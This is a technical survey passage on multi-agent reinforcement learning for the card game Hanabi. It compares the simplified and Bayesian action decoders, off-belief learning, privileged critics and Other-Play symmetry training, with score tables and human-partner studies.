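The teammates still need the executed action in training, because that action changed the game. If an agent preferred to give a hint but randomly discarded the only red 5 instead, its teammates can learn what it meant to signal from the greedy action, but they need the executed action to know that the red stack can no longer be completed.

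SAD uses a recurrent network that learns its own summary of the history, rather than computing the formulas above. Hu and Foerster think this summary is unlikely to match the exact beliefs. The extra input only removes exploration noise from the signal the network learns to interpret. Hu and Foerster also tested a version that learns from hidden-state labels, but the SAD scores below come from the version without them.

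In Hanabi, Hu and Foerster combined SAD with VDN, which adds up the agents' values. VDN keeps teammates' future exploration from affecting the value estimates, while SAD keeps their past exploration from affecting how an agent interprets their actions.

### The explicit version

SAD simplifies an earlier method, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) of Foerster and colleagues. Unlike SAD, BAD computes a public belief, a probability distribution over all the hidden cards given only what every player can see. Because this belief leaves out private information, all the players can calculate it separately and get the same result.

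BAD moves the randomness from the choice of action to the choice of a table. Before each move, it draws a table that assigns an action to everything the acting player might privately see. Both players use the same network and a shared random seed, so they draw the same table. The acting player looks up what it actually sees and takes the action listed there. Suppose the action in the table is to hint red if the partner's newest card is playable and to discard otherwise. A partner who receives a red hint then knows that its newest card is playable. Another table might use red hints for something else, but both players would know it. The team explores by trying different tables, and each action has an exact meaning within a table.

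The calculation is demanding because two players can start with $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands. BAD therefore keeps a separate distribution for each card and approximates each update from a sample of 3,000 hands during training and 20,000 in the final test games. Hu and Foerster object that BAD also needs expert knowledge of how the game works, and that it relied on population-based training, which trains many agents at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. Even after training, each BAD player must know the other's policy and the shared seed to update the public belief during a game, whereas a SAD agent only needs to see its partner's move.

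In two-player games, the BAD agent averaged 24.174 points when teams kept their points after losing all three lives, and 23.917 when such teams scored zero. The best of Hu and Foerster's 13 SAD runs averaged 24.01 under the stricter rule. SAD therefore reached about the same level without an explicit belief. Which of the two plays better is unclear, because BAD had not trained for the stricter rule and got a perfect score more often, in 58.6 per cent of games compared with 52.4 per cent for SAD.

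### What the extra input gained

Hu and Foerster first tested the extra input alone, in a small game that Foerster and colleagues had designed. Each of two players privately holds card 1 or card 2. Player 1 picks one of three actions, then player 2 sees that action and picks one too. The reward depends on both cards and both actions. If both players always pick the second action, they earn 8 points whatever the cards. They can earn 10 with every combination of cards, but only if player 1 uses its action to reveal its card and player 2 infers the card from that action.

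Independent Q-learners with a table of values averaged about 9.5 points in this game, roughly the same as BAD. When they also received their teammate's greedy action as input, they averaged 9.97, with a standard error of 0.02 over 100 runs. This is the clearest evidence for the idea, because the game requires communication through actions and the learners use no neural network or joint value that would complicate the comparison.

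The gains in Hanabi were less even. The table compares SAD with VDN, each trained 13 times for every team size. Each gain's standard error combines the errors that Hu and Foerster report for the two methods.

| Players | SAD mean score | Gain over VDN | Standard error of gain | Perfect games with SAD | Gain over VDN, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.87 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 47.9% | 2.9 |
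| 3 | 23.69 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 41.1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 23.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 29.4% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 22.06 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 7.2% | 5.0 |

Hu and Foerster describe SAD as significantly better with two, four and five players, in mean score, perfect games or both. The evidence is much stronger for five players, where both gains are more than three times their standard errors. With two and four players, the gain in mean score is only about one standard error and the gain in perfect games about 1.7, so these gains could be luck.

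SAD gave no gain with three players, where the best VDN run scored 23.99 and the best SAD run 23.93. Hu and Foerster don't explain why. SAD might help larger teams more because an agent has to interpret more moves between its own turns. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chance that at least one of those moves was drawn at random is 10 per cent with two players, 19 per cent with three and 34 per cent with five. This fits the five-player result, but by the same reasoning there should have been some gain with three.

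SAD also left plenty of room for improvement. Hand-written programs score close to 25 with three to five players by using "hat-coding", in which a single hint carries information for all the other players. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD may fall short because it doesn't explicitly explore the space of possible conventions. The extra input makes a convention easier to learn once the agents have found it by chance, but occasional random moves are unlikely to produce a code as elaborate as hat-coding.

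A later experiment weakens the case further. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a much faster training system and ten runs per method. VDN averaged 24.27 and SAD 24.26 with two players, and 24.32 and 24.24 with three. They concluded that with enough data SAD was "no longer helpful" for self-play scores. Hu and Foerster, who introduced SAD, both worked on this study. The result suggests that with two players the extra input mainly made learning faster. They published no such comparison for four players or for five, where the original gain was largest.

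### When the executed action is not the greedy one

Agents can stop sharing greedy actions after training only if the partner acts greedily and the agent can see which action the partner took. If the partner doesn't act greedily, its observed action is a poor substitute for the greedy one.

Suppose a SAD agent meets a partner that still explores with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In training, the extra input always held the teammate's true preference, so the agent had no reason to learn to doubt it. In the earlier example, it would treat the hand as certain to be one of the 10 per cent, when the correct probability is 95 per cent, or 70 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. An agent trained only on executed actions would at least have experience of moves that meant nothing. Partners that are still learning are even harder to play with, because their preferences also change. Nekoei and colleagues held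 their learner's partners fixed, and report that in preliminary experiments partners that kept learning were "extremely difficult for current methods".

Search can also separate the two actions. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022)

 describes how researchers improved SAD's scores with SPARTA, a method that simulates many continuations of the game before each move and may then choose a different action from the one the trained policy prefers. A teammate who read that action as the policy's choice would draw the wrong conclusion. In the account that *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* gives, the agents know whether an action came from the policy or from the search, so they again need information about a teammate's move that the move itself doesn't contain, this time during play.

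In many tasks an agent can't see its partner's action directly. A robot may detect that a box has moved without seeing who pushed it, or how hard. For such cases Hu and Foerster propose, but do not test, an inverse model, a network that learns to infer the action from the agent's observations and supplies it as the extra input after training. The model's mistakes would bring the blurring back. If it output a random action one time in ten and the true action otherwise, the correct belief would follow the same formula as with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Real mistakes would probably be less random and therefore worse, since an inverse model will tend to confuse actions with similar effects, such as braking gently and taking a foot off the accelerator.

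With human partners, the main problem is that they follow a different policy from the teammate in training. The formula for the greedy action removes every possibility under which the training teammate would have preferred another action. A person who discards for ordinary reasons can therefore lead an exact Bayesian agent to rule out the hand the agent actually holds. If the formula allowed for some exploration, that hand would keep a small probability, which later evidence could raise. Two SAD agents from separate training runs can have the same mismatch. In the Other-Play experiments of Hu and colleagues, one agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood it as "play your second card".

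Hu and colleagues also asked 20 people from a board game club to play with two bots. The players averaged 9.15 points with a self-play bot from Hu and Foerster's work and 15.75 with an Other-Play bot. Teams kept their points even if they lost all their lives, which happened in 85 per cent of games with the first bot and 45 per cent with the second. Both bots came from the SAD line of training, so the shared greedy action can't explain the difference. The result shows that a bot can be excellent at interpreting its training partner but poor at interpreting people.

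### Which later methods kept it

Other-Play can be added to any self-play algorithm. The 2020 paper added it to SAD, and so kept the shared greedy action, because SAD was then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. In 2026, Wolski and colleagues ran it on independent PPO instead, in a newer cooperative benchmark called Yokai. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses independent Q-learning without the shared greedy action as an input. Chirra and colleagues' two-player Hanabi comparison, published in November 2026, uses versions of independent PPO and off-belief learning as its learned baselines and doesn't include SAD.

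Forkel and colleagues instead made the actions noisier. They trained independent PPO with a large entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, and had the agents choose their most probable action only after training. Without shared greedy actions, two-player teams scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in within-method cross-play. With five players, independent PPO with a smaller bonus averaged 24.09 in self-play, about two points more than SAD in 2019. The same basic method had reached only 20.75 in experiments by Yu and colleagues, so the details and length of training can matter more than whether agents see each other's greedy actions.

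The worked example suggests why agents can learn from such noisy play. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the teammate's discard raises the probability of the matching hands from 10 to 70 per cent. If the best reply at 70 per cent is also the best at 100, an agent can learn it without seeing the greedy action. Noise does more harm when a reply is good only if the agent is nearly certain, such as playing a card when the team has one life left.

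Noise can also make a teammate too unreliable to depend on. Forkel and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can show Bob the animal, which deducts points from their score, or end the game for 1 point. If the deduction is 8, the pair earns 2 points when Bob guesses correctly, but Alice does better to end the game if he guesses wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. With enough noise to make separate training runs compatible, their agents ended the game. With a deduction of 3, Alice can tolerate wrong guesses up to 30 per cent of the time, and some noise levels led to compatible agents that still showed the animal. Sharing greedy actions would not help Alice when the deduction is 8, because she needs to predict what Bob will do next, and SAD only clarifies what a teammate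 has already done.

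## True values of hidden information as training targets

Seeing a teammate's greedy action removes the exploration noise from a signal, but the network still has to learn from rewards alone what the signal reveals about its own cards. A trainer can speed this up by supplying the true cards (the hidden-state labels of code L). The algorithm uses them only to correct the agent's predictions of its cards, never as input to the agent.

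### The auxiliary task

Hu and Foerster offered such an exercise as an optional part of SAD, and later papers call it the auxiliary task, or AUX. Besides its action values, the network outputs probabilities for whether each card in the agent's own hand is playable, discardable or unknown. If the red stack has reached 2, for example, a red 3 is playable, and a red 1 is discardable because the team no longer needs it. A red 5 is neither, so it presumably counts as "unknown".

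The algorithm adds the average prediction loss per card to the ordinary Q-learning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} -\log p(y_k \mid h)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$ grows with the Q-learning errors $\delta$, $n$ is the number of cards in the hand, and $y_k$ is the true answer for card $k$. If the network gives the red 3 a 70 per cent chance of being playable, that card adds 0.36 to the sum, compared with 2.30 at 10 per cent. Both losses train the same inner layers, so the summary of the game that the network uses to compute action values also has to keep whatever helps to identify the cards. After training, the developer can delete the extra output without changing how the agent plays.

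Papers describe the target differently. Hu and Foerster call the player's own cards the "natural choice" but used the three-way status in their experiments. Nekoei and colleagues describe code L in terms of the true cards. In the Other-Play study, Hu and colleagues describe the three-way version and call SAD with this task "specifically engineered for Hanabi". Either target requires the true cards, because whether a card is playable depends on what it is. But the three-way version also requires a developer to decide which facts about a card matter, and to decide again for a new task.

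### A small gain for two players and losses for more

The table compares SAD with and without the auxiliary task. The standard errors of the changes combine the errors for the two versions.

| Players | SAD | SAD with AUX | Change | Standard error of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.87 | 24.02 | +0.15 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 23.69 | 23.56 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 23.27 | 22.78 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 22.06 | 21.47 | −0.59 | 0.24 |

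With two players, the score of the best of the 13 runs rose from 24.01 to 24.08, and its share of perfect games rose from 52 to 56 per cent. With four players, the share of perfect games fell from 29 to 21 per cent, and with five it fell from 7 to 3 per cent. Both drops are about three standard errors. With three players, the loss is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance, so Hu and Foerster's claim that the task "drastically hurts" larger teams is too strong for teams of three.

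Hu and Foerster do not explain the losses. Larger teams may have more to gain from elaborate conventions such as hat-coding, in which the literal content of a hint hardly matters, and the auxiliary task may push the network towards the literal content. The five-player runs did become more alike, with the standard error of their mean falling from 0.23 to 0.08. Alternatively, the auxiliary task's loss term, which Hu and Foerster added without weighting, may simply have taken up too much of the network's capacity.

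The two-player gain disappeared when Hu and colleagues later reran the experiment on a faster training system. Adding the task to VDN left the two-player average almost unchanged and lowered the three-player average by 0.24, many times the standard error. The task is therefore not a good way to raise self-play scores. Its lasting benefit is that agents from separate training runs cooperate much better.

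### Why predicting facts may discourage private conventions

The Other-Play study's explanation is that the task encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. Grounded information is what the rules guarantee. For example, if a partner points to a card and the rules require that card to be green, it is green whatever the partner meant by the hint.

The prediction task may favour the literal content of hints because that content is useful from the start of training. Early on, the teammate's moves are close to random and carry no private meaning, but a green hint already identifies green cards. The prediction loss therefore rewards the network for using literal content before any convention exists. Literal content is also the same in every run, whereas a code such as "the fifth colour means discard your first card" arises by chance in one run.

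The prediction task doesn't prevent conventions, though. If a teammate has learned to hint red whenever the agent's newest card is playable, then "playable" is the right prediction after a red hint, and the loss rewards the network for learning the convention. To exclude such conventions, a method has to change what the agent assumes about the reasons for its partner's moves. Off-belief learning does this using a belief model.

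### Learned belief models

A belief model is a separate network that predicts the hidden information, and other parts of the program then use its answers. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, trained one to predict a player's hand $c_1, \dots, c_n$ card by card, from the oldest to the newest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(c_k \mid h, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

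The model bases each prediction on the earlier ones because the cards depend on each other. Suppose one of two cards is the only red 5, and each is equally likely to be it. If the model drew each card independently, it would predict a red 5 for both a quarter of the time.

A finished policy plays many games with itself, and the program stores each history with the true hand as training data. In 1,000 test games, the model trained on this data predicted cards considerably better than a calculation from hints and card counts alone, because it had also learned what the policy's moves imply. It was less accurate than exact beliefs, especially late in the game.

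During play, the agent searches as in SPARTA, but with hands drawn from the learned model instead of from exact beliefs. It departs from its trained policy only if another move is estimated to score at least 0.05 points more. This search raised the two-player average from 24.08 to 24.48. SPARTA reached 24.52 but took 215 seconds per game, compared with 47 for search with the learned model. In a variant with seven cards per hand, SPARTA ran out of memory, while search with the learned model still gained 0.59 points.

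After training, such an agent doesn't need the true cards, but during play it needs a simulator and a partner who follows the policy in the training data. When both players searched, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34, because neither was then following the policy that the other's belief model was trained on.

### Off-belief learning

In off-belief learning (OBL), the belief model deliberately assumes the wrong partner. The developer picks a starting policy $\pi_0$, usually one that chooses every action at random. The algorithm then trains a new policy $\pi_1$ as if all past actions had come from $\pi_0$ and all future actions will come from $\pi_1$. Let $\tau$ again be one possible account of the whole game so far. The value of an action is

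$$Q(h^i, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid h^i)}\left[R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right]$$

where $B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid h^i)$ is the probability of the account if everyone had followed $\pi_0$, $s$ is the present state in that account, and $\tau'$ is the account one step later.

A random $\pi_0$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1$ in the formulas for SAD. A hint about red then shows the agent which cards are red, but not why its partner mentioned them. SAD is designed to remove this loss of meaning, while OBL uses it to prevent conventions from forming.

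The agent still expects competent play from now on, which matters in the cat-and-dog game. In the version that Hu and colleagues tested, Alice can lose 5 points to show Bob the animal, or switch on a light without losing any. Self-play pairs agree on a code for the light and earn 10, but lose 10 with partners who learned the opposite code. An OBL Bob ignores the light, so Alice shows him the animal and they earn 5, whichever runs they come from. If Alice also expected Bob to move randomly in future, her best choice would be to end the game for 1 point.

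#### Why the result is unique

Hu and colleagues prove that $\pi_0$ determines a unique $\pi_1$ if the agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(h^i, a)/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed positive number. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. After the last move, no reward remains, so all values are zero. One move earlier, the value of each action depends only on the beliefs, which $\pi_0$ fixes, and on values already known. The formula turns these values into exactly one set of probabilities, even if two actions tie. The same step applies to each earlier move, back to the start of the game.

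Ordinary self-play lacks this order. A hint's meaning depends on how the partner gives hints, and how the partner should give hints depends on how the agent will interpret them. Several hint conventions can satisfy both conditions, and training settles on one of them by chance. OBL removes this circular dependence by fixing the interpretation in advance.

The proof requires players to take turns. If two robots choose at the same moment which way to swerve, neither has a past action to interpret, and OBL reduces to self-play. A developer can put the choices in an artificial order and hide the first choice from the second player until both have moved. Since the order can change the resulting policy, separate developers would have to pick the same order.

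#### The algorithm and its simulator

For Hanabi, the procedure is as follows:

1. Let $\pi_0$ play many games, store each history with the true hand, and train a belief model on them.
2. Let agents play real games with the policy in training, $\pi_1$. At each turn, the active agent picks an action $a$ after its history $h$.
3. Draw a fictitious hand from the belief model, put it in place of the real one in a copy of the game, and take action $a$ there.
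4. Let the partner reply in the copy, using $\pi_1$ and the history it would have had if the fictitious hand were real.
5. Move $Q(h, a)$ towards the target $r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_b Q(h'_{t+2}, b)$, in which the two rewards and the later history all come from the copy.
6. Take action $a$ in the real game as well, and continue from there.

Only the first step needs the true hands. The third and fourth steps need a simulator that can replace the hidden cards in the middle of a game, run forward from there and reconstruct what the partner would have seen. A Hanabi program can do this easily, but nobody can reset a real warehouse to a state in which a box had been on another shelf all morning. None of Nekoei and colleagues' six codes covers this requirement.

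A simpler version needs neither a belief model nor hidden-state labels. All players follow $\pi_0$ up to some step and $\pi_1$ afterwards, and the algorithm updates the values only at the step where they switch. The real hidden cards then have the right distribution. With a table of values, this version reaches the same policy if $\pi_0$ gives every action a nonzero chance. In Hanabi it would be impractically slow, because random players almost never reach the positions that good players reach. The belief model and the simulator therefore mainly save time, but in a large game the method is unworkable without them. In small tasks, a developer can also calculate the beliefs exactly, as *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does.

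#### How far agents get without conventions

With a random $\pi_0$, OBL agents averaged 20.92 points in two-player self-play over five runs. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of about another 28 per cent, and those that Hu and colleagues inspected were safe to play whatever their colour. VDN agents on the same training system averaged 24.27, so conventions and other inferences from a partner's behaviour are worth roughly three points. The best possible play without conventions may score a little higher than 20.92, since both networks are approximations.

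Developers can then use $\pi_1$ as the new $\pi_0$ and repeat the procedure. At the second level, an agent interprets moves as if a first-level agent had made them, so it can infer, for example, that a partner who passed up a promising move had a reason. Self-play scores rose to 23.41, 23.93 and 24.10 at the next three levels. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that earlier work measured the released agents' reliance on conventions at 1.57 percentage points at the first level and 21.68 at the fifth. The first-level figure is small but clearly above zero, so trained first-level agents come close to convention-free play but don't quite reach it.

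### Critics and teachers with hidden information

A trainer can also use hidden information without teaching the agent to predict it. MAPPO does this in Hanabi, where the critic receives the agent's own hand. Researchers call such extra input privileged information, and much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about which kinds help.

*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) makes the requirement easier to meet by proving that a critic can receive any signal that depends on the state, alongside the agent's history, without biasing the policy's updates. A laboratory could therefore train a robot's critic with one extra camera instead of a full record of the room. The proof uses the same kind of averaging as Lyu and colleagues' proof for critics that receive all the agents' histories. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat the full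 state. Both the proof and the experiments concern a single agent. In the multi-agent case, the bias affects only critics that receive the state without the histories, so *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) is too broad when it describes critics that receive all histories, or even the state, as giving biased updates.

Imitating a teacher that knows the true state is riskier. In the tiger game, the teacher never listens, because it already knows which door is safe. An agent that copies it would learn to open a door at once and choose the wrong one half the time. Ebi and colleagues suggest giving the teacher's choice to the critic instead. The agent can then learn for itself that listening is useful, while the critic uses the teacher's knowledge to estimate values.

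With several agents, the hidden information includes what teammates have seen. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers teams in which the algorithm trains some agents and the rest follow fixed policies. Earlier algorithms for this problem withheld the fixed teammates' histories from the critic. McAlinden and colleagues found that giving the critic those histories worked as well as withholding them, or better, across the tasks they tested. They also proved that neither choice biases the updates.

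They also worked out when the extra histories reduce noise. Suppose a teammate has privately seen good or bad news, with equal chances. After good news the team can expect 18 points, and 19 if the agent takes a certain action. After bad news the figures are 10 and 11. A critic without the teammate's history expects 14 points in both cases, so it rates the action at +5 or −3. A critic with the history rates it at +1 every time. But if the action always ended the game with 14 points, the first critic would rate it at 0 every time and the second at −4 or +4. If both critics use the same estimates of what an action earns, the extra histories help when

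$$\text{Cov}(Q, V) > \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(V)$$

where $Q$ is the expected return after the action, $V$ is the expected return before the agent has chosen, and both vary with what the teammate saw. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for MAPPO's gains in Hanabi, that a well-informed critic makes a good baseline.

Extra information can't help if the agents already see enough. In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), a critic with the global state estimated values much more accurately in scenarios that depended on facts hidden from the agents, but had little or no advantage where each agent's own view was sufficient.

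Some recent systems combine several of these uses. In *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic receives target locations and agents' positions, while a separate part of the network makes auxiliary belief predictions. The policies take these predictions as input, so this part is still needed after training, unlike the extra output in Hanabi. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses privileged information to train a decoder that aligns the agents' internal representations, and each agent then acts on its own observations.

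### Where the true values come from

The true values of hidden information are always available in a simulator, because the program needs them to run the task. In Hanabi, centralised training can supply them even without access to the program's internal state, because every player sees the others' cards and pooling the players' records reveals every hand. In the tiger problem, however, no player's record contains the tiger's position until someone opens a door.

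Outside a simulator, hidden information is sometimes revealed later. A Hanabi player turns up each card it plays or discards, so a trainer could then label the stored history with the true card. But cards still in a player's hand at the end stay hidden from that player, and they aren't a random sample. Players tend to hold on to 5s, for example, so training data limited to revealed cards would include too few of them. A partner who shares its record after the game can supply the missing values.

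Delayed targets work better when every true value eventually arrives. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) deals with a single agent whose observations reach it several steps late. A network learns to predict the present state from the last known state and the actions taken since then. The true state, which is the training target, appears a few steps later in the recorded data.

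A belief model can also generate some of its own targets, though nothing outside the model then corrects a mistaken one. Cui, Hu and colleagues introduced this in *Off-Team Learning* (2022) to fix a weakness in OBL. The first belief model learns from random games, which score close to zero, but the algorithm then uses it in games that reach about 20 points. In a harder version of Hanabi, without the usual check for impossible hands, the model produced a possible hand in only 83 per cent of steps. Their method draws a hand from the belief model during a skilled game, advances a copy of the game by one random move, and trains the model on the resulting history and hand. This raised the share of possible hands above 99.5 per cent. However, half the training games still used true hands, and Cui and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic that doesn't converge to the exact solution.

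A developer who knows how the state changes and how an agent's observations depend on it can compute the agent's beliefs with Bayes' rule, without any hidden-state labels. The planning methods that *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reviews all need such a model, or at least a simulator. If the agent has a partner, the calculation also requires the partner's policy, because the partner's moves are part of the evidence.

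Trainers can't collect true values for a human partner's intentions. They can ask players what they meant by a hint, but the answers may be reconstructions after the fact. Trainers usually predict people's actions instead. For the off-belief learning experiments, Hu and colleagues trained a network on 240,954 two-player games from Board Game Arena to predict each player's next action from that player's own view. Two copies of the bot averaged 21.01 points when playing together. The recordings provide a training target for every move, but they don't show whether a player discarded a card because of a hint or only because it was the oldest.

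## Symmetries supplied in advance

Off-belief learning avoids conventions by having the agent treat its partner's past moves as random. Other-Play discourages only conventions that single out one of several interchangeable things, such as one card colour out of five. It needs no belief model, but someone has to specify which things are interchangeable (code SYM).

### What counts as a symmetry

A symmetry renames the parts of a task without changing how the task works. In the definition that Hu and colleagues use, a symmetry $\phi$ rearranges the states, the actions and the observations so that, for every combination of them,

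$$T(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) = T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$$

$$O(\phi(\mathbf{o}) \mid \phi(\mathbf{a}), \phi(s')) = O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$$

$$R(\phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) = R(s, \mathbf{a})$$

The renamed actions in the renamed state have the same consequences, lead to the renamed observations and earn the same reward. Forkel and colleagues also require that a renamed starting state be as likely as the original and that renaming turn legal actions into legal actions.

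Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves in four directions through a room with the goal in the middle. Mirroring the room left to right changes nothing, as long as the actions "left" and "right" also swap. If the robot always started in the left half, the mirroring would fail the condition on starting states.

A symmetry also turns one policy into another:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(h)) = \pi(a \mid h)$$

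Suppose a Hanabi agent hints red when its partner's red 1 is playable. Swapping red and blue gives an agent that hints blue when its partner's blue 1 is playable. The swap doesn't change an agent that already does both. Researchers call a policy symmetry-equivariant if no symmetry changes it. Such a policy can still use colours, but it has to use them all in the same way.

Applying the same symmetry to both players' strategies leaves their score unchanged, but applying it to only one player's strategy can lower the score. For example, a robot that swerves right to avoid oncoming robots can collide with its mirror image, which swerves left.

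### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-Play makes this mismatch part of training. Instead of the self-play score, the algorithm maximises the average score with a relabelled partner:

$$J_{OP}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the list of symmetries, and each one is equally likely. In practice, this takes three steps:

1. At the start of each game, draw a symmetry at random for each agent separately.
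2. Translate each observation through the agent's own symmetry before its network receives it, and translate the chosen action back.
3. Update the network as in ordinary self-play.

Suppose one Hanabi agent sees the real colours and the other sees red and blue swapped. When the first hints red, the second receives a hint about blue. A private code in which "red" means "discard your oldest card" would therefore fail, but a hint about a playable red card would still work, because both the card and the stack it belongs on are blue to the second agent.

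The main theoretical result is that this training score equals the score of two players who each draw a relabelling of their own. The proof takes two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1\phi_2(\pi^2))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))\right]$$

The first step applies the same symmetry $\phi_1$ to both players, which leaves the score unchanged. The second step uses the fact that combining a fixed symmetry with a uniformly random one leaves every symmetry equally likely. Each player therefore effectively plays a uniform mixture of all relabelled versions of its policy.

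Two strangers who have used the same method but share no names are in the same position. Each has trained some version of the policy, and neither can tell which version the other has. Maximising $J_{OP}$ therefore maximises their policies' expected return when paired, provided that every training run produces a version of the same policy.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game for two strangers. Each chooses one of ten levers without talking to the other, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

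The nine levers are interchangeable, so every rearrangement of them is a symmetry. If both agents pick from these nine, an agent's partner is equally likely to pick any of them, so the expected payoff is $1/9 \approx 0.11$. No symmetry moves the odd lever, so two agents that both pick it always earn 0.9. Mixing the two strategies doesn't help. If both agents pick the odd lever with probability $p$ and otherwise pick one of the nine at random, their expected payoff is $0.9p^2 + (1-p)^2/9$, which is highest at $p = 1$.

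In 30 training runs per method, Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and also scored 0.9 with agents from other runs. Self-play agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with any other agents.

The 0.9 lever is the right choice only if the partner reasons the same way. A self-play agent never picks it, so an Other-Play agent paired with one earns nothing, while picking at random among the other nine levers would earn 0.11 on average. Hu and colleagues describe Other-Play as an equilibrium between learning rules, meaning that if one designer uses it, the other can't do better by using something else. This doesn't guarantee good results with a person or with an agent trained differently.

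### What the colour list leaves unprotected in Hanabi

Hanabi's rules treat the five colours alike, so the developer supplies all $5! = 120$ ways of rearranging them. Ranks are not interchangeable, because players must build each stack in order. When Hu and colleagues added this list to SAD, the average score with partners from other runs rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score hardly changed.

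That still left a gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play. Other-Play removes codes in which red means one thing and blue another, but agents can still agree that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", because swapping colours doesn't change this code. One of the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiments used this convention. The agent that coordinated best with others mostly used colour hints either to tell its partner to keep a card or, combined with a rank hint, to identify a card. Both conventions can be perfectly symmetry-equivariant and still be incompatible with each other. Other-Play also doesn't remove codes based on ranks, since the supplied symmetries never change the ranks.

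A complete and correct list of symmetries is not enough for coordination, because the result also depends on the underlying learning method. When *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gave all 120 rearrangements to independent PPO, the agents averaged 23.81 with their training partners but only 8.61 with partners they had not trained with.

### The test with people

In Hu and colleagues' test, 20 people each played one game with the Other-Play bot and one with the self-play bot, in random order and without knowing how either worked. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, each with a standard error of about 1.2. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot, so lucky cards could not favour one method. The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2, which would be very unlikely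 if the bots were equally good with people.

The test is less informative about Other-Play itself. It used only one bot per method, and the Other-Play bot came from a newer training set-up that generated games twice as fast. That bot was also trained with SAD and the auxiliary task, so it drew on centralised training, shared greedy actions, hidden-state labels and symmetries. The players knew Hanabi but weren't experts, and one game is too short for a person to get used to a partner.

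The self-play bot was also a weak baseline. Hu and colleagues mention a hand-written bot, designed to play with people, that had averaged about 15 points. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) lists the Other-Play result as the best documented average with human partners at the time, but its lead over the hand-written bot was less than one point.

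Later tests were less favourable. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu and colleagues, 2021), people clearly preferred a rule-based program called SmartBot to an Other-Play agent, although the scores did not differ significantly. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, in which 241 people each played four games with one bot and four with another. They rated the Other-Play bot's teamwork about as highly as SmartBot's and below that of the off-belief learning bots, even though the Other-Play bot had achieved the best average score with bots from other methods.

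SmartBot follows common human conventions, and an agent can't learn those just from being told that colours are interchangeable. The study also suggests that people dislike obvious mistakes. In games with other bots, the Other-Play bot played a card it could have identified as unplayable on about 1.2 per cent of its turns, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 per cent for the off-belief learning bots, so these mistakes probably explain only part of the difference in ratings.

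### Action names and the label-free coordination game

The argument for Other-Play assumes that the players share no action names, but people often share them. Hu and colleagues mention a well-known puzzle in which two friends lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. The puzzle is solvable because some places stand out to both friends. Without shared names, players can rely only on the structure of the task, meaning which actions lead where and what rewards they earn.

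Treutlein and colleagues turned this assumption into a formal problem, the label-free coordination game:

1. Give each designer a copy of the same task $D$ in which the states, actions and observations have new, randomly chosen numbers.
2. Let each designer train a whole team on that copy with a learning algorithm $\sigma$ and keep one agent from it.
3. Translate the agents back into the original task and let them play together. All the designers receive the resulting score.

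For two designers, the label-free coordination problem is to find the one algorithm that they should both use:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}\left[J\left(f_1(\boldsymbol{\pi}_1)^1, f_2(\boldsymbol{\pi}_2)^2\right)\right], \qquad \boldsymbol{\pi}_k \sim \sigma(D_k)$$

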